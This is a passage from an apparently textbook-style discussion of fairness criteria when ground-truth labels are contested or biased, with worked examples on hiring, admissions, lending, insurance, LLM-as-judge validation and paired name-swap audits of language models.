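Other labels depend on a contested concept. Two managers can watch the same person work for a year, agree about everything she did, and still disagree about whether she is a good employee, because one cares most about sales and the other about how she treats her colleagues. More observation wouldn't settle their disagreement. Disagreements about whether a joke is offensive are often of the same kind.

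Some tasks also have many acceptable outputs. If someone asks an image generator for a picture of a chief executive, a woman of 40 and a man of 60 would both be reasonable results. These difficulties can combine. For example, an old hiring file records past decisions about who would be a good employee.

### Past decisions as labels

Makhlouf and colleagues describe a system that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School. Its developers built it from records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which they took as a sign of poor English, and people whose first language wasn't English made more of these mistakes. The system came to link race, birthplace and address with rejection, and kept doing so after these applicants' English had improved.

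A test of equalised odds against the screeners' decisions would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and their aptitude test scores have the same distribution. Past recruiters hired the 40 men who scored at least 60 and the 20 women who scored at least 75. The table compares three models, using the recruiters' decisions as the label.

| | Copies the recruiters | Cut-off of 60 for everyone | Cut-off of 75 for everyone |
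|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Women selected | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| True positive rate, men | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 20/40 = 50% |
| True positive rate, women | 20/20 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| False positive rate, men | 0/60 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% | 0/60 = 0% |
| False positive rate, women | 0/80 = 0% | 20/80 = 25% | 0/80 = 0% |

Only the model that holds women to a higher standard satisfies equalised odds. The two models that treat men and women with equal scores the same fail, because their decisions differ from the recruiters' past decisions more often for one sex than for the other. When those past decisions are the labels, a "true positive" is a candidate selected by both the model and the recruiter, and equalised odds measures whether the model reproduces the recruiters' decisions equally well in both groups. Yu and colleagues make the same point about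 bias that a model inherits from human decisions.

Fidelity can still be worth measuring. An employer that has good reason to trust its old decisions may want to know whether automating them has introduced a new disparity. But the result should be reported as agreement with past recruiters.

### Do these criteria preserve bias?

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) turn this observation into a general argument against using such criteria to make decisions in Europe.

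1. A fairness metric is "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces its labels without error is certain to pass. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 13 meet this definition, including equalised odds, equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration. (Two of the 13 do so only if the labels can be predicted without explicit use of race or sex.)
2. The labels often contain the effects of past inequality, such as prejudiced hiring or unequal schooling.
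3. Anyone who makes such a metric the standard for decisions therefore accepts that inequality as a starting point, perhaps without noticing.
4. European Union non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that keep groups unequal as well as treating like cases alike.
5. So where the labels contain a significant disparity, people who rely on a bias-preserving metric should have to justify it. Wachter and colleagues recommend "bias transforming" metrics instead, such as independence and conditional parity, which a perfect copy of the labels can fail.

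In 2020, the pandemic prevented pupils in England from sitting their A-level exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to assign marks. It fitted each school's marks to that school's earlier results, so strong pupils at historically weak schools had their marks capped. After a public outcry, officials raised marks to the levels that teachers had predicted. Both sets of marks stood in for exam results, and nobody can check either set because the exams never took place.

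The definition in step 1 applies equally to a hiring manager's decisions and to a laboratory's findings. If the label is a biopsy result, it is reasonable for a perfect classifier to pass, and Hardt and colleagues counted this property as an advantage of equalised odds. Wachter and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to decide whether the disparities in the labels are acceptable before using the metric. Their argument is therefore much stronger for labels that record decisions than for labels that record facts.

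"Preserving" is also too strong a word for some of the 13. The recruiters in the example hired 40% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 20 points. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both sexes satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 44% of men and 32% of women, a gap of 12 points. The gap shrinks because the model makes mistakes, which is little reason to prefer it. Calibration comes closer to preserving the gap. If each score equals the hiring rate of the people who have it, the average scores must be 0.40 for men and 0.20 for women, however poor the individual predictions are.

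Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees nothing wrong with the existing inequality has no reason to object to preserving it. They also concede that their preferred metrics can do harm. A lender that equalized its approval rates might lend to people who can't repay, and some of them could go bankrupt.

The legal steps from the aim of the law to a particular formula are also open to dispute. Wachter and colleagues say that courts are moving towards substantive equality, but that specific duties to promote it exist only in a few narrow cases. Their earlier paper, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), argued that European law deliberately has no fixed test for discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) finds that assumptions about values often remain implicit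 in both the law and the metrics.

A requirement to give reasons survives these objections. Someone who tests a hiring model against old hiring decisions should be able to explain why those decisions are the right standard. Wachter and colleagues apply this requirement less strictly to diagnosis and debugging, where the choice of metric doesn't determine anyone's outcome.

### Choosing an outcome that can be observed

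A college might try to avoid the problem by changing the label from "admitted" to "graduates with high marks", as in Makhlouf and colleagues' earlier example.

The main gain is that the records can now contradict the admissions officers. Suppose the college has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It admits 300 from group A, of whom 150 graduate with high marks, and 200 from group B, of whom 120 do. If the label is "admitted", the officers were right about everyone by definition. The graduation results show a success rate of 50% in group A and 60% in group B, which may mean that the officers demanded more of group B. (It may not, because averages over all admitted students can differ even under a single standard, as they did for the lender's two groups of borrowers.)

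But the college knows the new label only for the 500 applicants it admitted, whereas it knew the old one for all 2,000. Without further assumptions, it could have admitted anywhere from 18% to 100% of the potential high achievers in group A and from 13% to 100% of those in group B. The college now has a problem of selective labels instead of a missing true answer. This is some progress, because bounds and random admissions can help with selective labels, while no amount of data will reveal who "should" have been admitted.

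The college also influences the new outcome, because students' marks depend on teaching, money and how welcome they feel, as well as on their ability when they applied. Wachter and colleagues raise the same problem about employees who fail probation, some of whom may have failed because the workplace was hostile.

People can also disagree about what admission is for. Yu and colleagues note that American colleges often weigh academic, contextual and nonacademic factors together, without a fixed rule. A medical school that wants more doctors in rural areas could reasonably admit somebody with a lower chance of top marks and a higher chance of working there. If the school trains a model on marks, it settles the disagreement about its purpose through its choice of label. The observed data can't justify that choice, though it may be a good one.

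### Labels as a distribution of opinions

When people disagree about a concept, an auditor can keep the disagreement in the data rather than follow the usual practice of taking a majority vote and discarding the other answers. Yu and colleagues describe research by Liu and others that treats each item's label as the distribution of answers a whole population would give. The answers of the few people who labeled the item are then a sample from that population, as in an opinion poll.

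It helps to find out first why annotators disagree. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity from vagueness. A task is ambiguous if annotators lack context, such as who a remark was meant for, and supplying that context may remove the disagreement. A task is vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Somebody then has to write a definition, and people may go on disputing it.

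Suppose a tenth of a platform's users belong to a religious minority. A joke about the minority offends 90% of its members and 30% of everyone else, which is 36% of all users. A majority vote of all users would label the joke "not offensive", but a vote of only the minority would label it "offensive". Both figures are correct, so the platform has to decide whose opinion it wants to measure and disclose that choice.

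Once it has decided, it can test something that looks like separation. Let s be the share of the chosen population who would call a post offensive. The requirement is

P(removed | s, G = A) = P(removed | s, G = B), for every share s

Comparing how a system treats posts from different groups that the same share of people object to would detect a system that removes group A's posts when 40% of people object and group B's only when 60% do. It wouldn't detect prejudice in the population itself. If most people read one dialect as rude, the share who object will be too high for posts in that dialect, and a system that follows public opinion will pass the test.

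Estimating s takes more annotators than estimating a majority usually does, and the wording of the question matters too.

### Raters who accept more than one answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a single rater finds several answers reasonable, which they call **rating indeterminacy**. They focused on the now common use of one language model as a "judge" to rate another system's outputs. Developers usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with human raters, who have to pick one answer for each item.

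Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty consider only "toxic" reasonable, 30 consider only "not toxic" reasonable, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 must choose and 30 of them say "not toxic", the comment gets 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 against. A language model's ratings could reflect the same mixture of views but favor "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable, which would give 60 votes for "toxic" and 40 against. The majority labels would then differ even though the mixture of views was the same.

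The votes alone can't show this, because a result of 40 to 60 would also come from 40 people who accept only "toxic" and 60 who accept only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish the two cases, even if raters never make careless mistakes. The remedy is to let raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" and tell them to use it when both answers would do. For the comment above, 70 of the 100 raters would then accept "toxic". In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

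The researchers also compared five commercial language models as judges of toxicity in Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human ratings. Raters had to choose one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the standard method picked the best judge. When they assumed 30%, it picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions to keep or remove a comment matched people's 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small.

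That result depends heavily on an assumed number. The final version of the paper is more convincing, because it covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models. In the worst case, judges chosen by the standard method performed 31% worse than those chosen using all the answers that raters found reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues did not compare groups of people, but their findings matter for fairness. If posts in one dialect are ambiguous more often, a judge that resolves ambiguous posts differently from the human raters will appear to disagree with them mostly about that dialect. An auditor could mistake this for prejudice, or miss a real prejudice that runs in the opposite direction. Correcting the judge with a small sample of human ratings, as in prediction-powered inference, won't help if those raters also had to pick one answer.

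### Comparing two sets of decisions

Some tests don't require any view of the right answer. Yu and colleagues proposed one called **differential parity**, which compares two sets of decisions about the same people. Suppose two recruiters, Ruth and Sam, each assess the same 200 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 16 |
| Only Ruth says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only Sam says yes | 10 | 16 |
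| Both say no | 40 | 64 |
| Ruth's selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Sam's selection rate | 50% | 32% |

The result of an equalised odds test can depend on whose decisions the auditor treats as the truth. If the auditor uses Ruth's decisions, Sam passes, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. If the auditor uses Sam's decisions, Ruth fails, because her true positive rate is 80% in group A and 50% in group B.

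Differential parity avoids this by looking at the difference between the two decisions about each person, and requiring that it not depend on the group:

(R₀ − R₁) has the same distribution in group A and in group B

where R₀ and R₁ are the two recruiters' decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Sam's decisions minus Ruth's average 0 in group A and 0.12 in group B. Compared with Ruth, Sam therefore favours group B by 12 percentage points. Swapping the recruiters changes the sign but not the finding. It doesn't tell us whether Sam is too generous to group B or Ruth too harsh, and if both share a prejudice, the comparison will show nothing.

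In practice, Yu and colleagues compare the average differences and report a relative bias only if it is significant at the 5% level and larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Sam and Ruth's difference is large enough but narrowly misses significance, so the auditor would need more than 100 applicants per group. Comparing averages is also a weaker test than the definition. If Sam reversed 20 of Ruth's decisions in group B, ten in each direction, and none in group A, the averages would be equal even though the two recruiters disagreed only about group B.

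Recruiters rarely assess the same applicants, because it doubles the work. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing recruiters through a model instead. They train it on the decisions of one recruiter, Ruth, then measure how far its predictions differ from her decisions on her applicants and from those of a second recruiter, Sam, on his. Subtracting one result from the other should roughly cancel the model's errors and leave an estimate of how the recruiters differ, provided that the two sets of applicants are alike and the model errs in the same way on both. In tests that included 5,500 photographs of faces, all rated for attractiveness by the same 60 people, false alarms and missed biases each occurred less than 10% of the time.

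The method can also compare current decisions with an agreed set of past cases. An admissions committee may be unable to write a complete rule for whom to admit, but its members might agree that one year's decisions were acceptable. The committee can then test later decisions against that year's. This makes the standard explicit, although the standard is still only as fair as the people who agreed on it.

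### Changing only the name

In a **paired test**, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses. The two applicants are equally qualified by any definition that doesn't depend on that signal, so the tester doesn't have to choose a definition.

Economists have long used this method on employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with names typical of white people 2.1 percentage points more often than those with names typical of Black people. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each. Both applicants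 in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers had each model act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one applicant at a time.

Only pairs that get different answers affect the measured gap:

gap = (pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes − pairs in which only the Black-named applicant does) / all pairs

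GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. It gave the same answer for both names in the other 94% of pairs. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, most strongly Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black names by about 0.4 points, but these gaps were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear difference.

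The researchers ran a similar test for sex, using 48,048 pairs per model. The table gives both results, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (no clear difference) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear difference) | +0.11 (no clear difference) |

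Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has reversed between generations of models, and suggest that changes in training after 2023 are responsible. The newer models' results are solid for this prompt, but the comparison includes only one older model. Newer models may also respond unusually to these names because the lists come from well-known studies of discrimination.

A screener can show a small gap in a paired test and still reject real applicants from one group at a much higher rate. Suppose it rejects everyone who has been out of work for a year. It passes the test because it treats résumés that differ only in the name the same way. But if more people in one group have been out of work that long, perhaps because more of them care for children, it will reject more of that group. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the rule is justified, which a paired test can't determine.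 Nor does the test measure how well a screener selects applicants, since one that accepts everyone has a gap of zero.

Test results also depend on which signal is used to indicate a group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which tests language models on résumés with names from eight combinations of race and sex, treats these categories as labels for what a name signals, not as facts about real people. A name can also suggest age or social class. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias could vary with the cue.

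The same paper describes a test in which Vohra and Ravikiran gave a language model applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons they had specified in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model was asked to rate or rank applicants made about as much difference as the applicants' group did. An employer that uses a language model to rank applications should therefore run the test on its own prompt and procedure rather than assume that Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no results apply.

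### Testing a set of outputs

A single picture of a chief executive can't be unfair in the sense of being wrong, but a thousand of them can show a pattern. The natural measure is a selection rate, such as the share of pictures that show a woman, and the difficulty is deciding what to compare it with. Makhlouf and colleagues cite a figure of 5% for the share of women among the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies, and note that Google changed its image search to show a higher proportion. A generator that showed women 5% of the time would reflect that figure, and one that showed them half the time would reflect the population. Both targets are defensible for different uses, and the pictures can't decide between them. (Equal selection rates have other weaknesses as a standard, even where the target is clear.)

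The tester also needs enough pictures. If a generator shows women half the time in the long run, a batch of 100 will usually contain 40 to 60 women, so a batch with 42 is no evidence of bias. The tester also needs to check whether the prompt has a right answer. A request for the current chief executive of a named company does, so a generator that changes that person's sex has made a factual error.

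A tester can also run paired tests on open-ended text, for example by asking a model for reference letters for two people who differ only in name. Counting particular words is straightforward. Wachter and colleagues cite evidence that human referees call men "brilliant" and women "hard-working", and a tester could count how often a model does the same. But judging whether one letter is warmer than the other requires raters, which brings back all the problems of contested labels.

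### Reviewing the procedure

Some fairness questions concern how a decision was made, and a reviewer can examine these without labels. The reviewer can ask who defined "good employee", what evidence they used, and whether anyone from the affected groups took part. The reviewer can also submit the same application twice to see if the result changes, and check whether rejected applicants get a reason and a realistic chance to challenge the decision. At St George's, such a review might have led someone to ask why spelling mistakes counted so heavily against medical school applicants.

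Wachter and colleagues propose that before organisations deploy a system, they establish whether there is a significant disparity between groups and, if so, what justifies it. The justification often relies on explanatory variables such as salary or length of employment. Developers could pick the variables that make their system look best, so Wachter and colleagues want organisations to publish these choices with summary statistics, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them.

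A well-run procedure can still produce bad decisions. A company may document its criteria, apply them consistently and hear every appeal, yet the criteria may favour people who resemble its current staff. A review can reveal that preference, but people still have to decide whether it is acceptable.

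## Is a criterion that ignores labels safe when labels are doubtful?

The selection guides described earlier recommend independence to users without reliable labels. Independence requires a system to select the same share of each group. It is practical because an auditor can count the loans or job offers in each group without knowing who deserved one, and mistakes in the labels cannot change the count.

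There is also a moral argument for independence. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, accepts that people differ in ability and ambition, but a defender of independence can argue that these differences cancel out over large groups. If they do, a lasting gap in outcomes suggests that one group had fewer opportunities.

The mathematical case depends on base rates. If equal shares of two groups are truly qualified, a system that never made a mistake would select equal shares. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, say that a system amplifies a disparity when the gap in its selection rates is larger than the gap in the true base rates. With equal base rates, any gap in selection is amplification, and only independence rules it out. With unequal base rates, independence limits how accurate a system can be:

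highest possible accuracy = 1 − (gap in true base rates) / 2

In the lending example, 50% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, so no rule with equal approval rates can have an average accuracy across the two groups above 85%. With 100 applicants in each group, a lender could reach that limit by approving only the 50 people in group A who would repay and, in group B, the 20 who would repay plus 30 who would default.

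The argument for independence is therefore strong if true base rates are equal. Doubtful labels are a poor guide to whether they are.

### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability, from the measurements available, such as a test score. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so any claim that a decision is fair requires an assumption about them, and the paper describes two such assumptions.

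- **"What you see is what you get"**: the measurements reflect the real qualities closely. If the records show a gap between groups, the gap is real.
- **"We're all equal"**: the groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter, so a gap in the records comes from how somebody measured them.

Yeom and Tschantz prove that each assumption supports a different criterion. If the records are accurate, a system that satisfies equalised odds cannot amplify a disparity, and a perfect system satisfies equalised odds. If the groups are equal, the same two statements hold for independence. So two people who both want to avoid amplifying disparities can choose different criteria because they disagree about whether the records are accurate or the groups are equal.

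Friedler and colleagues point out that a person can distrust the records without believing the groups are equal, because biased measurement can widen a gap that already exists. The two worldviews are therefore not the only options. They cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students. That is a good reason to doubt that equal scores mean equal ability, but we can't tell from it how large the gap in scores would be on a better test.

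Suppose an employer's records describe 50% of group A and 20% of group B as good workers. A careful review finds that managers overlooked half of the good workers in group B, so the true figure is 40%, still 10 percentage points below group A. If the employer now selects 50% of each group, it will select at least 10 unqualified people from every 100 in group B. If it selects 40% of each, it will reject at least 10 qualified people from every 100 in group A.

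For cases like this, Yeom and Tschantz propose a compromise. They let α (alpha) be the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, and require

gap in selection rates ≤ α × gap in recorded base rates

An α of 0 gives independence. In the employer's case, α is 10/30, or one third, so a gap of up to 10 points would pass. This approach is more realistic than either worldview, but α can't be estimated from the biased records, and the employer knew it only because of the review.

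The formula also assumes that the real gap is no larger than the recorded one, which can be false. In the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues, costs understated how ill Black patients were, so the real difference in need was larger than the recorded one. If a hospital had distrusted its labels and used independence instead, Black patients' share of the automatic places would have fallen from 17.7% to about 12%. Choosing equally ill patients of both races at the threshold would have raised it to 46.5%.

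"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ today but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a college that wants admission to act as a social equaliser and so admits applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. The college's reason for choosing independence doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are, so the college should defend it as a view about what admission is for.

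### Equal rates with unequal accuracy

Suppose the groups really are equal. Each has 100 people, 50 of them qualified, and an employer selects 50 from each group. In group A, it selects exactly the qualified people. The table compares this with two ways of selecting from group B. One of them is random selection, for which the table shows average results.

| | Group A: the 50 qualified people | Group B: 50 people at random | Group B: the 50 unqualified people |
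|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 50/50 = 100% | 25/50 = 50% | 0/50 = 0% |
| False positive rate | 0/50 = 0% | 25/50 = 50% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Precision | 50/50 = 100% | 25/50 = 50% | 0/50 = 0% |

Independence holds in every case. The last column is an extreme that Yeom and Tschantz use to make the same point. The system judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other wrongly, yet the selection rates are equal. An auditor who has only the decisions sees 50 people out of 100 selected each time, and would need the true labels to tell the columns apart.

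If s is a group's selection rate and p its true base rate, the most that anyone can conclude from these two numbers is

max(0, s + p − 1) / p ≤ true positive rate ≤ min(s, p) / p

If 50 of 100 people are qualified and the system selects 50, the true positive rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. The range becomes narrow only when the system selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone. If it selected 90 people, at least 40 of the 50 qualified ones would be among them, so the rate would be at least 80%. If it selected 10, the rate could be at most 20%.

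An employer could produce the results in the middle column without any ill will. Its recruiters may know which schools and previous jobs indicate skill among applicants from group A, but know little about those common in group B. If the company tells them to equalise selection rates, they'll fill group B's places more or less by guesswork. Half of the people they hire from group B will then struggle, compared with nobody from group A, and managers may take this as evidence against the group. A reviewer who read the applications might notice that the choices in group B followed no pattern, but only with an opinion about which qualifications matter.

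Independence also says nothing about people who never apply. In an example from *Relative notions of fairness*, a random half of one group's loan applicants decide not to apply. The approval rate among the remaining applicants is the same as before, so a bank that had discouraged them would still pass. (Separation and sufficiency have this weakness too.)

### Bias that returns through an explaining variable

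Conditional parity, a seemingly sensible refinement, compares selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. However, the variable used to judge that likeness may have the same recording bias as the label.

Ruf and Detyniecki suggest previous convictions for fraud as a legitimate reason for an insurer to investigate a claim. Suppose an insurer has two groups of 1,000 customers, each customer makes one claim, and 100 customers in each group have committed fraud before. In the past, investigators looked much harder at group B, so they caught twice as many offenders there as in group A. The insurer now investigates every claim from a customer with a fraud conviction and a random 5% of the other claims.

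| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who have committed fraud before | 100 | 100 |
| Customers with a conviction for it | 40 | 80 |
| Investigated, among those with a conviction | 40/40 = 100% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Investigated, among those without | 48/960 = 5% | 46/920 = 5% |
| Investigated, among all customers | 88/1,000 = 8.8% | 126/1,000 = 12.6% |

The insurer satisfies conditional parity perfectly, yet it investigates about 81% of past offenders in group B and 43% of those in group A, even though the groups have the same history of fraud. A plain comparison of selection rates would have revealed a gap, but conditioning on the explaining variable hides it. The problem can grow, because more investigations in group B will lead to more convictions there, which will justify more investigations next year.

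Anyone who uses conditional parity because the labels are doubtful should check who produced the variable they condition on. If the same investigators, managers or police officers also produced the labels, the variable is doubtful for the same reason. Publishing the unconditional gap alongside the conditional one lets readers see how much of the gap conditioning removes.

### Training on labels that are wrong in one direction

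The discussion so far has covered what independence can reveal about a finished system, but developers also use fairness criteria as constraints in training. The software then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on the training data among those that satisfy the criterion. For this use, a surprising result complicates the advice to avoid criteria that rely on doubtful labels.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether a constraint can lead the software to the rule it would have found with correct data. They assume the following:

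1. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group, and is wrong about the same share, η (eta), of the people it selects and of those it rejects. The groups therefore have equal true base rates.
2. The data on group A, the advantaged group, are correct.
3. In group B, some qualified people are missing from the data, or somebody has labelled them unqualified, or both. Which qualified people this happens to is random. Unqualified people may be missing too, but nobody labels them qualified.

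Suppose group A has 400 people, group B has 200, and half of each group is qualified. The best rule selects half of each group, and 90% of the people it selects are qualified, as are 10% of those it rejects. Now suppose biased managers recorded a random half of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. The table compares three rules.

| | Best rule for both groups | Best rule for A, reject all of B | Reject everyone |
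|---|---|---|---|
| Errors according to the records | 100 | 90 | 250 |
| Real errors | 60 | 140 | 300 |
| True positive rate in the records, A and B | 90% and 90% | 90% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| False positive rate in the records, A and B | 10% and 37% | 10% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| Selection rate, A and B | 50% and 50% | 50% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

Without a constraint, the software rejects everyone in group B. The best rule would select 100 people from that group, 90 of whom are qualified, but the records label only 45 as qualified. According to those labels, rejecting all 100 produces 45 errors, while selecting them produces 55.

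Equal opportunity prevents the software from rejecting all of group B, because it would then also have to reject all of group A, where the labels are good and the errors would be obvious. The software ends up with the best rule instead, which satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased records. The managers' mistakes were random among qualified people, so they don't change the rule's true positive rate, which is 90% in both groups.

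Blum and Stangl prove that this works when group A is large enough and the best rule is accurate enough. When mislabelling is the only problem, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group B's share of the population and ν (nu) is the share of its qualified people who have the wrong label. The first term is the cost of giving up on group A, and the second is what the records suggest about group B. In the example, r is 1/3, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.5, so the sum is 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.5 and the condition holds. If group B is no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, it holds however many of the labels are wrong, short of all of them. If group B is the majority and most of its qualified people have the wrong label, it can fail, and the software will reject everyone.

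Equalised odds doesn't work here because wrong labels make the best rule fail the constraint. The rule selects 45 mislabelled people, who are counted as false positives and raise the recorded false positive rate in group B to 37%. The software therefore has to use a worse rule.

The results for independence are less clear than Blum and Stangl's summary suggests. They prove that independence fails when qualified people are missing from the data. If half of the 50 qualified people in a group of 100 are missing, a perfect rule selects 25 of the remaining 75, or a third, compared with half of group A. Blum and Stangl state that independence has similar limitations when people are mislabelled, but they don't prove it. In the table, the best rule has equal selection rates because changing a label doesn't remove anybody from the data. It also makes the fewest recorded errors of any rule with equal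 selection rates, so independence would recover it too.

| Constraint in training | Qualified people in group B are missing | Qualified people in group B have the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule |
| Equalised odds | Can recover the best rule | Fails |
| Independence | Fails if checked on the training data | Can recover the best rule |

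A developer with a complete list of applicants could avoid the failure in the bottom row. Selection rates don't require labels, so the developer could check independence on the full list, where the best rule would pass.

Anyone who relies on the theorem still has to choose a worldview, because it assumes equal base rates. Suppose the best rule selected only 20% of group B and was still wrong about 10% of the people it selected and 10% of those it rejected. It would select 18 of every 26 qualified people in group B, a true positive rate of 69% compared with 90% in group A. Equal opportunity would then rule it out even if the labels were perfect. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they cite crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates.

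A simpler remedy is to give extra weight to group B's positive labels until its base rate matches group A's. This works for either kind of bias alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B are qualified. If two-thirds of the 300 unqualified people are missing and half of the qualified ones have the wrong label, the data contain 200 people, 50 of them labelled qualified. The recorded base rate is still the true 25%, so if group A's is also 25%, the method changes nothing. Equal recorded base rates therefore don't show that the labels are correct.

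### What it means for a criterion to be robust

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, ask whether a system trained to satisfy a criterion on biased data will make decisions that also satisfy it when judged by the true data. If so, they call the criterion robust. In their model, a company sets a threshold for each group on a single score, and base rates may differ between groups.

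| Error in the training data | Independence | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Still holds | Still holds | Violated |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Still holds | Generally violated | Still holds |
| Scores in the disadvantaged group measured wrongly | Generally violated | Generally violated | Generally violated |

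Equalised odds needs both error rates to be equal across groups, so either kind of labelling error can break it. As an exception to the last row, equal opportunity still holds if only unqualified people's scores are wrong, and equal false positive rates still hold if only qualified people's scores are wrong.

Independence survives both kinds of labelling error because changing a label doesn't change who is above the threshold. The labels still affect where the company puts its thresholds, so a system can get worse while still satisfying independence. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group have the wrong labels, a company that imposes independence or equal opportunity sets thresholds at least as high as before for both groups. It therefore turns away at least as many people from each and does no better, and usually worse, by its own measure of profit. If few people in the disadvantaged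 group are qualified, small amounts of bias move that group's threshold more under independence than under equal opportunity.

The bottom row shows that a criterion can fail even if it ignores labels. Suppose a company sets thresholds to equalise selection rates on old data in which one group's scores were too low. If it then applies those thresholds to new applicants whose scores are correct, the selection rates will differ. Anyone can easily discover this by counting the new decisions.

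Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory by changing labels in real datasets. In American census income data, they relabelled a growing share of low-earning men as high earners. Relabelling each further 10% of these men widened the gap in true positive rates by about five percentage points in systems trained for equal opportunity, but barely changed the gap in selection rates in systems trained for independence. In German credit data, equal opportunity held up better than the theory predicted, partly because few people in the older group had bad credit to begin with.

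Another experiment used credit scores for Black and white Americans, with a lender that loses ten times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. When Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black applicants, a lender with no fairness constraint soon refused all of them. Every constraint they tried prevented this, including the ones that are not robust. Like Blum and Stangl's theorem, this result supports using some constraint when labels are biased against one group. But Liao and Naghizadeh treat the original datasets as correct, and these may contain errors too.

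### Why a useful constraint can be a poor test

Requiring independence during training can help software find the best rule, even though a system that selects at random from one group also passes a test of independence. Training also minimizes errors, so when the software has to select a certain share of group B, it selects the people who seem most likely to be qualified, based on the labels and features. Random mislabelling halves the apparent chance that any given person in group B is qualified, but it doesn't change the order of those chances. An auditor who compares only selection rates doesn't measure errors, and so can't distinguish this software from a system that selects at random.

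Training under independence would therefore go wrong if the labels in group B were pure guesswork, because they would contain no information about who is better qualified. The software would still have to fill its quota from group B, but the people it selected would be no more likely to be qualified than the rest of the group. The result would be the middle column of the earlier table.

Once developers have trained a system to meet a criterion, testing it for the same criterion reveals little. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) relates this to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Yeom and Tschantz take a similar view and offer no algorithm for removing the disparities they define. They want a failed test to start an investigation, since the problem could be a faulty model, uninformative features or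 a bad label, and forcing the numbers to match would hide the cause.

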